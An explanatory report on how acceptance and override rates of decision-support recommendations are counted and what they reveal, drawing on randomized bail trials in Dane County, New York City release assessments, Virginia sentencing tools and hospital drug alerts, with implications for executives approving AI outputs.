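# How often professionals accept or override recommendations from decision-support tools, and what this predicts about executives using AI

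## What do acceptance and override rates measure?

A decision-support tool is software that recommends an action to a person who keeps the authority to decide. Judges in many American courts receive a score and a recommendation before they set bail. Hospital software warns doctors about a drug dose while they are typing the order. AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in many steps) stop for permission before they delete a file or send a payment. The software usually records what it recommended, and that record or a related one shows what the person did next.

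Researchers and managers tend to summarize these records as a single rate. The acceptance rate is the share of recommendations shown for which the professional then did what the tool recommended. The override rate is the share for which the professional did something else or dismissed the message. These rates depend heavily on how the software counts, and the acceptance rate doesn't distinguish professionals who changed course from those who had already decided to do the same thing. So a hospital whose doctors override nine alerts in ten doesn't necessarily have a problem with its doctors or its alerts, and an executive who approves 95% of what an AI system drafts doesn't necessarily trust it and hasn't necessarily stopped reading the drafts.

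### What the tools log

A recommendation here is any output that favors one action over others, such as a score with advice attached, an alert, a ranked option, or a request for approval. The logs differ a good deal between these types.

Courts mostly use tools that give a score along with advice. Pretrial risk assessments estimate whether a defendant will miss court or be arrested again before trial, and often come with a release recommendation. Dozens of American jurisdictions give judges the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), according to *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026). The PSA uses the defendant's age and eight facts about criminal history to produce two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for new criminal activity, and a yes-or-no flag for violence. A local formula converts the scores into a recommendation about release and bail. Researchers count an acceptance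 if the judge's order matches the recommendation, but the file doesn't show whether the judge read the assessment, so a match doesn't necessarily mean the recommendation influenced the order.

An alert is a warning or reminder that the tool shows without being asked while the professional is working, and the log mostly records the click that closed it. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) describes an alert for high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. The doctor could accept a preselected order, override the alert and pick a reason from a list, or defer it to the next visit. Some alerts are hard stops, which block the action until the user changes it or gets permission. Others are lines of text beside the order that need no answer, so analysts have to infer the doctor's response from what was ordered afterwards.

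When a tool requests approval, it has already prepared the action, and the log shows approvals, rejections and sometimes edits. If a manager clicks through such a request without reading it, the log records an acceptance, whereas a doctor who dismisses an ordinary alert unread goes on with the original order, which is recorded as an override. A very high override rate in a hospital and a very high acceptance rate in an office could therefore both come from people responding without reading.

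### How counting changes the figure

Clicking "accept" does not guarantee that the recommendation is followed. In the kidney-disease alert, the click moved the order into a shopping cart, where the doctor could still sign it, leave it pending or cancel it. *Protocol for a Single-Arm Pilot Clinical Trial* (2025), a plan for testing an alert about opioid overdose, allows for this. The planned measures include the share of alerts that lead to an accepted order for naloxone (the drug that reverses an overdose), the share of patients with at least one such order, and the share of alerts where the doctor selects the order but never signs it.

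The acceptance rate can depend heavily on whether it is calculated per alert or per patient. Suppose an alert recommending a drug appears at five visits by one patient, and the doctor orders the drug at the fifth. Acceptance is 20% per alert and 100% per patient, and both figures are correct. *Effect of knowledgebase transition of a clinical decision support system* (2023), a study of drug alerts in an emergency department, used a unit between these two. When the same doctor received several alerts in a row about the same drug for the same patient, the analysts counted one order because they considered the doctor to have one intention. Their data could not show whether a doctor had switched to a different drug because of an alert, so they counted the new drug as a separate order.

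The largest effect of a counting rule comes from an emergency department in Seoul. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) examined drug alerts from August 2019 to June 2020, which appeared as lines of text that doctors didn't have to answer. In an earlier study, the team counted an override whenever the log showed no change to the order, and found a rate of 61.9%. In the 2022 study, they read the patients' records and also counted an override if the doctor deleted the order and then prescribed the same thing again within 48 hours. The rate was 92.9%.

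The two rates are not directly comparable. Park and colleagues also attribute the gap to their choice of 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode and to a change in the database behind the hospital's alerts. The sample itself gives better evidence of misclassification. The log classed 200 of its 382 alerts as overridden and 182 as not, but after the review, 355 counted as overrides. Doctors had therefore overridden at least 155 of the 182 alerts they had apparently obeyed, a discrepancy that is hard to explain away, although the sample's 92.9% override rate is not an estimate for the whole department.

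Acceptance rates also depend on how partial compliance is counted. *Substantial reduction of inappropriate tablet splitting with computerised decision support* (2009) followed 136 alerts about doses that would have forced patients to split unsuitable tablets. Prescribers adjusted the product or the dose after 69 of them, an acceptance rate of 51%. Only 60 of these adjustments clearly improved the prescription, and counting only those gives 44%. In nine other cases the prescriber removed the dosing instructions or took the drug out of them, so counting any change after an alert would give 57%. A reader who sees just one of these percentages in an abstract can't tell which changes were counted.

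An override rate also doesn't show whether the professional was right to override. An override is appropriate if later review or outcomes show that it was justified. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020), a review of 23 studies, found override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%, while the share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. Because that share varied so widely, the override rate is a poor measure of the doctors' judgment.

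### Acceptance and influence in Dane County

Even a perfect count of matching decisions doesn't show what the professional would have decided without the tool. The Associated Press (2019) described a bail hearing in Dane County, Wisconsin, for a man with three pending misdemeanor cases and a missed court date. The court commissioner, Brian Asmus, called it a close call, said he would go along with the PSA, and released the man on a signature bond, a signed promise to return that requires no deposit. This counts as an acceptance whether or not Asmus would have released the man without the PSA.

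Two further quantities separate these possibilities. Baseline agreement is how often the professional would have chosen the recommended action without seeing the recommendation. Influence is the acceptance rate minus baseline agreement, which is the change that the recommendation caused. In a single case, no one can observe both what the professional decides with the recommendation and what they would have decided without it. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) notes that an analyst can rerun software on an old case (backtesting), but cannot learn how a loan officer who had the tool would have decided the same application without it. Across many cases, though, an analyst can estimate influence if chance determines whether the professional sees the recommendation.

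From the middle of 2017 to the end of 2019, court staff in Dane County calculated the PSA for every eligible case but printed it for only about half. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports that a clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived. The judge (in this county, a commissioner like Asmus) received the scores, the recommendation and the criminal history behind them only if the number was even. In every case, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and could hear from the lawyers. Because staff had also worked out the recommendation for the odd-numbered cases, researchers could check how often the judge's decision matched a recommendation the judge had never seen.

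In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024; published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2025), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analyzed 1,891 first arrests from the first twelve months, about 40% of the cases enrolled in the trial. The tables give the number of cases in each combination, with the share of that group in brackets.

Judge did not see the recommendation (943 cases):

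| Judge's decision | PSA favored signature bond | PSA favored cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 510 (54.1%) | 195 (20.7%) |
| Cash bail | 89 (9.4%) | 149 (15.8%) |

Judge saw the recommendation (948 cases):

| Judge's decision | PSA favored signature bond | PSA favored cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 543 (57.3%) | 162 (17.1%) |
| Cash bail | 70 (7.4%) | 173 (18.2%) |

The judge's decision matched the PSA's recommendation in 716 of 948 cases (75.5%) with the printout and 659 of 943 cases (69.9%) without it. Seeing the printout therefore raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0, so the true effect plausibly lies between about 2 and 10 points. A court that kept records only of the cases with the printout might overestimate this influence and conclude that the PSA was steering three-quarters of its bail decisions. Without the printout, the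 judge would have disagreed with the PSA in about 30% of cases, and seeing it removed roughly a fifth of those disagreements.

The 5.6 points measure the printout's effect on the whole hearing. The prosecutor and the defense lawyer also had access to it, according to the summary of the trial's final report, so some of the effect may have come through their arguments.

The overall bail rate would have hidden the influence altogether. The judge ordered 705 signature bonds in each group, about 75% of cases both times. Agreement rose because some decisions became stricter and others more lenient, in nearly equal numbers. The cell counts show how agreement changed for each kind of recommendation:

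| PSA favored | Agreement, recommendation unseen | Agreement, recommendation seen | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 43% (149 of 344) | 52% (173 of 335) | 8 points |
| Signature bond | 85% (510 of 599) | 89% (543 of 613) | 3 points |

The judge accepted 89% of the PSA's lenient recommendations and 52% of its strict ones, but a similar gap existed before the judge saw any recommendations. The acceptance rates therefore do not show that the judge deferred to the PSA more when it was lenient. Advice to set cash bail raised agreement by more percentage points, while advice to release on a signature bond removed a larger share of the existing disagreements (about 23% against 15%). The standard errors of the percentage-point changes, calculated from the same counts, are roughly 4 points for cash bail and 2 for signature bonds, so the trial cannot establish which kind of advice influenced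 the judge more.

Influence is also a net figure. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, sort decisions by what the professional would do with and without the recommendation. A decision is always aligned if it matches the recommendation either way, never aligned if it matches neither way, yielding if it matches only when the professional sees the recommendation, and contrarian if it matches only when they don't. Influence equals the yielding share minus the contrarian share. If Dane County had no contrarian decisions, then 5.6% of decisions were yielding and 69.9% were always aligned. If it had some, the yielding share was higher, up to 30.1%. The totals cannot narrow this range, though it would be strange for a judge to regularly reverse a decision because the recommendation agreed with it.

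### Influence without better decisions

The PSA changed the judge's decisions a little, but Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant difference in their accuracy, whether the outcome was a missed court date, a new crime or a new violent crime. They call a decision correct if the judge sets cash bail for someone who would otherwise miss court or commit a new offense, or a signature bond for someone who would not. No one can observe how a defendant given cash bail would have behaved without it, but because the PSA was provided at random, the difference in error rates between cases with and without it can still be measured. A judge who followed every recommendation would have set cash bail in about 36% of cases, compared with about 25% for the actual judge. The analysis indicates that this would have meant more unnecessary cash bail, so more influence might well have done harm in this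 court.

These were interim data, but the full trial had similar results. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the final report, which covers cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Among defendants with a score of 5 out of 6 for new criminal activity, 45% received a signature bond when the recommendation was available and 58% when it was not. Bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference. Yet 28% of defendants in the PSA group and 27% in the other went on to new criminal activity, and missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly. Griffin and colleagues' best guess is that the PSA sorted defendants poorly by risk in this county and that bail deterred few of them. They estimate that only about 5% would have behaved differently because of bail.

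Dane County kept the tool. *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019) announced that staff would print the assessment for eligible defendants in custody generally from January 3, 2020. The Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* reports the null result and says the PSA is still in use, with commissioners free to disregard it.

A sister trial in four Utah counties suggests that an acceptance rate may say little about a tool's influence. Judges there decided from paper files without a hearing. Imai and colleagues report 9,855 first arrests, and their figures imply that judges matched the PSA in about 42% of cases without seeing it and about 48% with it. The acceptance rate was 27 points lower than in Dane County, but seeing the PSA raised agreement by about 6 points in both places. Utah's judges were much harsher than the tool even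 without seeing it, setting cash bail in many cases where it recommended release, and this accounts for nearly all of the gap in acceptance rates.

Even when a log has no baseline, the acceptance rate sets an upper limit on influence. If doctors accept 10% of alerts, the alerts changed at most 10% of decisions. If managers accept 90% of requests, the requests may have changed anywhere from none to 90% of decisions. We can therefore infer more about influence from a low acceptance rate than from a high one, although people usually worry about high rates.

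### Rare outcomes and rare errors

Agreement also rises when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose a tool and a professional each flag 5% of cases, and their decisions are unrelated. They agree that a case is fine 90.25% of the time (0.95 × 0.95) and agree on a flag 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05), so they match in 90.5% of cases by chance. A professional who never flags anything matches the tool 95% of the time while rejecting every warning it gives. Agreement rates in radiology need particular care because most scans are normal. Dane County's outcomes were less lopsided, but two unrelated decision-makers with the same bail rates as the judge and the unseen PSA would still have agreed in about 57% of cases. Reporting agreement separately for each recommended action addresses this problem, as in the table for cash bail and signature bonds.

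The same arithmetic makes the acceptance rate a poor measure of oversight when a tool is usually right. The detection rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the professional rejects. Suppose a manager reviews 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong. A perfect checker rejects exactly those 50, for an acceptance rate of 95% and a detection rate of 100%. A manager who rejects 50 at random has the same acceptance rate but catches two or three errors, a detection rate of about 5%. A manager who approves everything catches none, yet has an acceptance rate only five points higher than the perfect checker's. An ordinary approval log doesn't show which recommendations were wrong, so measuring the detection rate requires reviewing them afterwards or planting known errors.

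### Designs that can isolate influence

Random withholding, as in Dane County, is the most direct method. The software computes a recommendation for every case but shows it only in a randomly chosen subset. The practical drawback is that an institution has to be willing to hide advice it believes in.

When random assignment is impossible, researchers may be able to use a score cutoff. If a tool recommends bail at a score of 60 and release at 59, defendants with those scores are nearly alike but get opposite recommendations. A jump in judges' decisions at the cutoff is then caused by the recommendation, provided nothing else changes there. The estimate applies to cases near the cutoff, which are often close calls, and may not hold for the rest. Researchers can also use a staggered rollout, in which some offices receive the tool earlier than others. They compare how decisions change in offices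 that have the tool and in those still waiting for it. This works only if decisions in both groups would have changed in parallel without the tool. Ben-Michael and colleagues cite earlier studies of both kinds, but prefer random assignment because it ensures by design what researchers using the other methods have to assume.

A cheaper variant is to run the tool silently first. Steele, Eisert and colleagues (2005), in *The Effect of Automated Alerts on Provider Ordering Behavior*, tested alerts that matched prescriptions against laboratory results in a primary-care clinic. The rules ran in the background for 17 weeks before doctors saw any alerts. According to *Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems* (2005), a short account of the study, when the rules called for a laboratory test, doctors ordered it 39% of the time in the silent phase and 51% of the time afterwards. The difference puts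 the alerts' influence at 12 percentage points, whereas reading 51% as an acceptance rate would credit them with the correct order in about half of cases.

Before-and-after comparisons may overstate a tool's effect because they also capture anything else that changed in the meantime, such as staff training. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (2025), a review, found that 50 of 56 before-and-after or time-series studies reported better prescribing, compared with 8 of 13 randomized trials. We would expect this gap if the weaker designs overstated the benefits of alerts, but it doesn't prove that they did, because the studies covered different alerts and small trials can miss real effects.

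### Repeated exposure

All of these designs can still treat a tool's influence as fixed, though a professional may respond quite differently to a tool on the tenth use than on the first. Alert fatigue lowers acceptance because people pay less attention to alerts after receiving too many, or too many irrelevant ones. Automation bias, a tendency to follow a tool's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it, raises acceptance if it grows with use. Wang and Baiocchi found 274 randomized trials of algorithm-assisted decisions published between January 2023 and June 2026. All of them exposed at least some people to the tool more than once, but only 51 examined whether the effect changed with repeated exposure.

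Wang and Baiocchi propose measuring several separate effects on the quality of decisions. The immediate effect is the change when a professional first receives assistance. The habituation effect compares a professional who has had assistance on every case so far with one who is receiving it for the first time at the same point. The sum of these two is the overall effect of having the tool throughout. The skilling effect compares someone who has just lost the tool after long use with someone who never had it, and a negative value would mean that the tool had eroded the person's own ability. A tool that helps at first and then less and less has a positive immediate effect and a negative habituation effect. The cause could be over-reliance or growing indifference, which call for opposite remedies, so Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviewing the users as well.

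Randomly withholding a tool's recommendation case by case, as in Dane County, can therefore understate the tool's influence. Suppose that constant use would eventually add 20 points to agreement, on top of the immediate effect, as the professional got used to following the tool. A trial that shows the recommendation in half of cases gives the professional half the exposure. Under the simplest of Wang and Baiocchi's models, the habit then grows only half as strong, and the trial misses 10 of the 20 points. A judge may also absorb the tool's way of weighing a criminal record and apply it in hearings without a printout, which raises the baseline and shrinks the measured influence. The Dane County researchers tested for such spillover between cases and found none, but acknowledged that their test may have been too weak to detect it. The county has had no randomly withheld cases since January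 2020, so it has had no way to repeat the measurement.

Wang and Baiocchi's alternative, the stepped double wedge, assigns each professional to a schedule. Some have the tool throughout, some never have it, and the rest either gain it or lose it at staggered dates. At any moment, researchers can therefore compare new users, long-time users, people who have just lost the tool and people who never had it. In Wang and Baiocchi's simulations of growing automation bias, the design needed about 175 decision-makers to estimate the overall effect more accurately than case-by-case withholding when the bias was strong, and more than 3,600 when it was weak. A hospital network might be able to enroll 175, but a county court with a handful of commissioners or a company's executive committee could not.

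## How often do judges follow risk assessments?

Few courts have withheld a tool's recommendations at random, as Dane County did. Elsewhere, researchers mostly compare the recommendation in each file with the judge's order. This gives an acceptance rate, but doesn't show how often the judge would have made the same decision without the tool. In American courts, these rates run from about 15% to over 80%. The range partly reflects what judges think of the tools, but much of it depends on how many people the tool recommends releasing and how many the judge would have released anyway.

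### From case file to recommendation

New York City's Release Assessment resembles other pretrial tools, but it estimates only whether someone will return to court, not whether police will arrest them again. Goh, Rempel and Weill (2025) describe the process in *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment*. Staff of the city's Criminal Justice Agency interview people in the courthouse holding cells before arraignment, the first hearing in front of a judge. They combine the answers with the official criminal record to score seven factors, including earlier warrants, recent convictions, pending cases and how settled the person's housing is. Total scores run from 0 to 25, and a higher score means a better chance of attending every court date. Two research teams looked for the most predictive factors in more than 1.6 million arrests from 2009 to 2015, according to the New York City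 Criminal Justice Agency.

The tool recommends release on recognizance (ROR) for defendants who score 19 points or more. ROR means the defendant goes home on a promise to return to court, with no bail or supervision. For scores from 12 to 18, the recommendation depends on the charge, because the designers assumed that judges would want more certainty before releasing someone accused of a violent felony. The tool can also recommend against ROR or give a neutral "consider all options".

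The judge, the prosecutor and the defense lawyer all receive the result, but none of them has to act on it. The judge can order release on recognizance (ROR), supervised release, bail, or detention without bail (remand). New York law requires judges to impose the degree of control that will reasonably assure the defendant's return, and prohibits them from setting bail because they think someone is dangerous. But judges must also weigh factors listed in the law, and the tool omits some of these, such as a history of using or possessing guns. A judge can therefore have a legal reason to depart from the score.

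### New York City, 2021 to 2023

Goh and colleagues compared the tool's recommendation with the judge's order in 251,917 arraignments. They left out cases that ended at arraignment, defendants under 18, and people who had no recommendation, for example because they declined the interview. The tool recommended release on recognizance in 88% of cases, and judges granted it in 63%.

Acceptance depended heavily on the charge. Judges followed recommendations for ROR in 83% of misdemeanor cases, 51% of nonviolent felony cases and 30% of violent felony cases. In the violent felony cases where the tool recommended ROR, judges instead ordered supervised release 29% of the time and bail or remand 41% of the time. Among violent felonies, acceptance was lowest for gun charges, at 11%, compared with 48% for assault.

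In felony cases, judges agreed with the tool much more often when it recommended against ROR, withholding it in 96% of violent felonies and 89% of nonviolent ones. In misdemeanor cases, they agreed with recommendations against ROR 75% of the time, somewhat less often than with recommendations for it. The charge seems to have mattered at least as much as the recommendation, since misdemeanor defendants still had a 25% chance of ROR when the tool recommended against it, close to the 30% chance for violent felony defendants when the tool recommended it.

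Goh and colleagues regard this as a mistake because people accused of violent felonies are, if anything, more likely to return to court. Among defendants who were recommended for ROR and released, 92% of those charged with violent felonies attended every court date, compared with 90% overall. But these percentages cover only people judges released, and the others might have done worse.

The tool recommended ROR at almost the same rate for each racial group, but judges followed that recommendation more often for white defendants. In violent felony cases, it recommended ROR for 78% of Black and Hispanic defendants and 77% of white defendants. Among defendants with that recommendation, judges granted ROR to 26% of Black defendants, 32% of Hispanic defendants and 43% of white defendants. They set bail or remand for 44%, 39% and 29% respectively. After Goh and colleagues controlled for charge,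 criminal record, housing and other factors, the gap between Black and white defendants shrank from 17 percentage points to 9 for ROR and from 15 to 6 for bail. So about half of the ROR gap, and more of the bail gap, is associated with factors such as old warrants and unstable housing, which the score already included and judges in effect counted again. The rest could reflect bias or differences between cases that the controls missed, since the data did not include the exact charge.

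The boroughs differed most in nonviolent felonies. Judges in the Bronx followed 72% of recommendations for ROR and judges in Brooklyn 58%, while the other three boroughs were between 39% and 43%. Bronx judges were also far more likely than judges elsewhere in the city to grant ROR when the tool recommended against it, doing so in a third of nonviolent felonies and half of misdemeanors. Their leniency raised their acceptance rate when the tool recommended ROR and lowered it when it didn't, so the 72% is not evidence that they trusted the tool more. In violent felonies, acceptance was between 27% and 33% in every borough.

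Acceptance also changed over time. Between 2021 and 2023, it fell in Queens from 38% to 27% for violent felonies, from 50% to 40% for nonviolent felonies and from 86% to 78% for misdemeanors. In Staten Island, the rate for violent felonies rose from 26% to 35%. Citywide rates changed by at most 4 points. A larger drop came in 2020, when judges followed 44% of recommendations for ROR in violent felony cases in the first weeks of the year and 33% by the last quarter.

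Goh and colleagues could not tell whether the judges had looked at the recommendations, so none of these rates measures the tool's influence.

### How the threshold decides who looks strict

Suppose a judge and a tool rank 100 defendants in the same order of risk, and the judge releases the safest 60. If the tool recommends releasing the safest 90, the judge overrides it 30 times, always by being stricter. If the tool recommends releasing only the safest 40, the judge overrides it 20 times, always by being more lenient. The judge makes the same 100 decisions in both cases, so the number and direction of overrides differ only because the tool's threshold does.

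New York's figures are close to the first case. The table compares the actual acceptance rates for ROR recommendations with two limits, calculated from the shares that Goh and colleagues report. If judges' decisions to grant ROR had been unrelated to the tool's advice, the acceptance rate would have equaled the share of all defendants who got ROR. If the tool had recommended ROR for everyone who got it, the acceptance rate would have reached the ceiling in the last column.

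| Charge | Tool recommended ROR | Judges granted ROR | Acceptance rate | Rate if unrelated to the tool | Highest possible rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent felony | 79% | 25% | 30% | 25% | 32% |
| Nonviolent felony | 77% | 42% | 51% | 42% | 55% |
| Misdemeanor | 92% | 78% | 83% | 78% | 85% |

The tool recommended ROR for 79% of violent felony defendants, but judges granted it to a quarter of them. At that rate, judges could have accepted at most 32% of the tool's ROR recommendations, and they accepted 30%. About 95% of the violent felony defendants who got ROR had been recommended for it, so the low acceptance rate mostly comes from how few people the judges released, and much less from whom they chose to release. These figures don't show whether the judges or the tool had the better threshold for release. But training judges to trust the score would barely change the acceptance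 rate unless they also released more people.

Judges elsewhere have been more lenient than the tool. In Dane County, for example, most of the judge's overrides were decisions to release. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk assessment in criminal courts, points out that choosing a threshold is a question of values that can't be answered with data. Someone has to decide how many people it is acceptable to jail unnecessarily to prevent one missed hearing or new crime.

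### Differences between judges

Individual judges vary widely around the average for their city or borough. *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment Instruments More Often?* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024), published by the research organization RAND, found that when the tool recommended release, 15% of judges followed the recommendation less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed it more than 70% of the time. The area a judge represented, the judge's age and their previous occupation helped predict how often they followed it, but half of the variation was not explained by anything the researchers observed about the judges.

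Judges who often accepted the tool's recommendations released more than three times as many defendants as judges who rarely did. Yet the two groups' defendants had the same rate of recidivism, and racial gaps in detention were smaller among judges who followed the tool more often. Anwar and colleagues infer that the judges who rarely followed the recommendations could release more people without reducing public safety.

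This is decent evidence that the strict judges' overrides did little to improve safety. It is weaker evidence that the tool deserves the credit, because lenient judges would often agree with a recommendation to release even without seeing it. The conclusion about safety also depends on the two groups of judges receiving similar defendants.

Judges in some other courts have followed recommendations much less often than judges in New York. In Cook County, Illinois, judges departed from a new tool's bail recommendations in 85% of more than 1,500 cases, according to a 2016 press report cited in *Judging Risk* (Garrett and Monahan, 2018). *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) found that Pennsylvania judges overwhelmingly ignored the recommendations of a sentencing risk tool the state introduced in 2020.

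### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia has one of the longest records of judges using such a tool. Its legislature wanted to keep a quarter of nonviolent offenders out of jail or prison, to free beds for violent offenders who would be serving longer terms. The state's sentencing commission built a risk score for people who faced jail or prison for drug, theft or fraud offenses, and introduced it statewide in July 2002. The commission set the cutoff so that the 25% with the lowest risk would fall below it. For those offenders, a ticked box on the cover sheet recommended diversion, which meant probation or, in more serious cases, a shorter jail term instead of prison.

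Stevenson and Doleac (2019) studied how judges used risk assessments in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, with data mostly from mid-1999 to mid-2004. Judges followed 44% of the recommendations for diversion. They also diverted 16% of the defendants who had a risk score but were not recommended for diversion.

Stevenson and Doleac used the cutoff to estimate the recommendation's influence. Defendants just above it, who had narrowly missed the recommendation, were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison than those just below, and their sentences were about 23% longer. Some diverted people still spent time in jail, so the effect on incarceration doesn't exactly match the effect on diversion. Still, a 6-point effect near the cutoff suggests that many of the 44% would have received a lenient sentence without the recommendation.

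The tool nevertheless did not reduce incarceration. Stevenson and Doleac compared changes in sentencing for eligible defendants with changes for people whose offenses the tool did not cover, and found no net difference in how many went to jail or prison or for how long. Judges had apparently treated a tick as a reason for leniency and a missing tick as a reason for a harsher sentence. Sentences fell by roughly 7% for the fifth of defendants with the lowest predicted risk and rose by about 10% for the fifth with the highest. There was no robust evidence that reoffending fell, although shifting jail time toward riskier people should have reduced it.

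Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* (2024) reports a more favorable result from over 50,000 Virginia convictions, with markedly less jail time in cases where judges relied on the tool. Both studies could be right, because a tool can shorten sentences for people it rates as low-risk and leave total sentence length unchanged if judges become harsher with everyone else.

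Defendants' youth explains many of the departures. Being under 30 added 13 points to the Virginia risk score, while five or more previous adult incarcerations added only 9. But judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy. They were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to divert defendants under 23 than older defendants with the same score and the same sentence recommended by the state's guidelines. Stevenson and Doleac estimated by simulation that if judges had always followed the tool, young people's incarceration rate would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older people's, instead of the actual 4.

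Stevenson and Doleac tested whether judges departed from the tool's recommendations to correct its errors. They built a second risk score using machine learning, but it didn't predict the departures, so they found no sign that judges were acting on better information about risk.

The tool's influence faded quickly. The jump in sentences at the cutoff was largest in the first two years, shrank the next year, and was statistically indistinguishable from zero in most later periods. The share of low-risk defendants whom judges diverted also fell, from 45–50% in the early years to 35–40% by 2017. Training and novelty may have made judges pay attention at first, or they may have tried the tool and found it uninformative. Garrett and Monahan's figures fit the trend. Of 3,396 people whom the tool rated as low-risk, 42.2% received an alternative sentence, usually local jail instead of state prison.

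Virginia revised the tool in 2013 and removed employment and marital status from the score. Stevenson and Doleac found no change in sentencing or reoffending afterwards. In the final version of their article, published in 2024, they keep their main conclusion that the tool brought no detectable gain in public safety or reduction in incarceration. They add that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for young defendants.

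### What judges say about the scores

In Garrett and Monahan's survey of Virginia judges, about half said they always or almost always considered the risk assessment result, and 38% said they relied mainly on their own experience. Some welcomed the tool as a way to reduce sentences, while one said he or she paid little attention to the risk worksheets and added, "I also don't go to psychics." Judges had received almost no training on the tool, and some didn't fully realize it was available.

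*Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2024) draws on interviews, held between July 2022 and July 2023, with 27 of the 61 judges who were handling pretrial hearings in four large urban courts. Many of them thought that the scores gave too much weight to some facts and missed others. One judge described rejecting a recommendation for maximum conditions or electronic monitoring for a 62-year-old accused of having a tenth of a gram of crack. The defendant's long record had produced a high score. Esthappan later watched the same judge detain a man with a low score because he had carried a gun with an extended magazine, which the score did not take into account. Similar reasoning may help explain New York's 11% acceptance rate for gun charges.

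*The Intuitive-Override Model* (DeMichele, Comfort and colleagues, 2021) reports something similar from judges in three places that used the PSA. The judges found it hard to reconcile a statistical score with what they were trying to learn about the defendant's life. They also considered how blameworthy the defendant was, based on past crimes and especially past violence. A risk score isn't meant to measure blame, so a judge who cares about blame will sometimes depart from even a perfect prediction.

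Fear of bad publicity makes judges more likely to override recommendations to release than recommendations to detain. If a judge releases someone who then hurts another person, the newspapers may report it, and some of these judges have to stand for reelection. The press rarely covers a defendant who was jailed but would have behaved well at home. Following a tool that recommends release for most people therefore means taking the risk that worries judges most.

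The same fear can make a score useful for deflecting blame. One judge admitted citing the score to justify releasing someone the victim wanted locked up. Esthappan also watched judges open hearings by saying that a validated risk assessment guided their decisions, and then detain people "despite" their scores. A mention of the score in a transcript is therefore poor evidence that it changed the decision.

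Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders may have changed real sentences by giving judges cover. It could only lengthen the permitted sentence, and only for people with high scores. But after Virginia introduced it in 2001, sentences for rape fell by about 24% relative to sentences for offenses without a tool. Stevenson and Doleac favor an explanation that several judges suggested to them, that a low score gave judges something to point to if a lenient sentence went wrong. This is conjecture, but it is hard to see another reason for the fall, since the tool gave judges no figures on how often sex offenders reoffend.

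### How modest are the effects?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from studies published mostly between 2010 and 2025 that risk assessments have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They also see no sign that judges rely too much on the assessments.

The first conclusion is well supported for averages, but less so for close cases. In Dane County, in the Utah counties and at Virginia's cutoff, the estimated influence was around 6 percentage points. But Albright, an economist who studied bail in Kentucky from 2011 to 2013, found that lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in close cases. These results are compatible because a recommendation that often changes decisions in close cases may still change few decisions overall. In Virginia, the average effect on sentence length was zero because longer sentences for some people offset shorter ones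 for others.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review also cites a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies that associated risk tools with "small" reductions in incarceration, with an odds ratio of 0.63. That effect looks larger than "small". If half of defendants would otherwise have been incarcerated, that ratio would lower the share to about 39%. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, which is a better reason to discount the figure than its size.

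These records don't establish whether judges rely too much on risk assessments, because they don't show how often judges catch the tool's mistakes. Override rates of 50% or 70% do show that judges don't simply do what the tool says, and judges in Virginia followed it less over time, whereas growing automation bias would have the opposite effect. But judges might reject most lenient advice out of caution and still accept strict advice that they should question. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang compared judges' overrides with an algorithm's predictions and found that only some judges did better than the algorithm.

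At least one judge Esthappan interviewed described taking the shortcut that the review did not find. He normally wanted to know why a score was high, but he said that when he had no time to read the file, he went straight to the number. This may not be rare, because hearings in these courts lasted from 30 seconds to 15 minutes.

The finding is also limited mostly to simple tools. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi identified only one real-world use of advanced machine learning in criminal risk assessment, at Pennsylvania's parole board. Most of the other tools add up points from a short list of facts, such as age and past convictions. A judge can usually find these facts in the file, so a judge who distrusts the score can ignore it and lose very little information.

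## How often do clinicians accept computer alerts?

Clinicians override about four in five warnings about drug interactions. They appear to reject advice more often than most judges do, but a drug alert usually appears after the doctor has chosen the drug, so accepting it nearly always means changing their mind. Judges see a risk assessment before deciding, and would often have made the same decision without it.

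### From order to log entry

Suppose a hospital patient takes the antidepressant citalopram, and a doctor enters an order for the antibiotic azithromycin. Both drugs can lengthen the QT interval, a part of the heartbeat that doctors measure on an electrocardiogram (ECG), and a very long interval can lead to a dangerous heart rhythm. The ordering software checks the new drug against the patient's other drugs in a database of known interactions, finds this pair, and shows a pop-up alert before the doctor can sign the order.

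The pop-up names the two drugs and the risk, and may suggest another antibiotic or a repeat ECG. The doctor can cancel, change or keep the order. A doctor who keeps it typically picks a reason, such as "will monitor as recommended", from a short list. The log records the time, the drug pair, the doctor's response and a reason code, but not whether the doctor read the warning or ordered the ECG.

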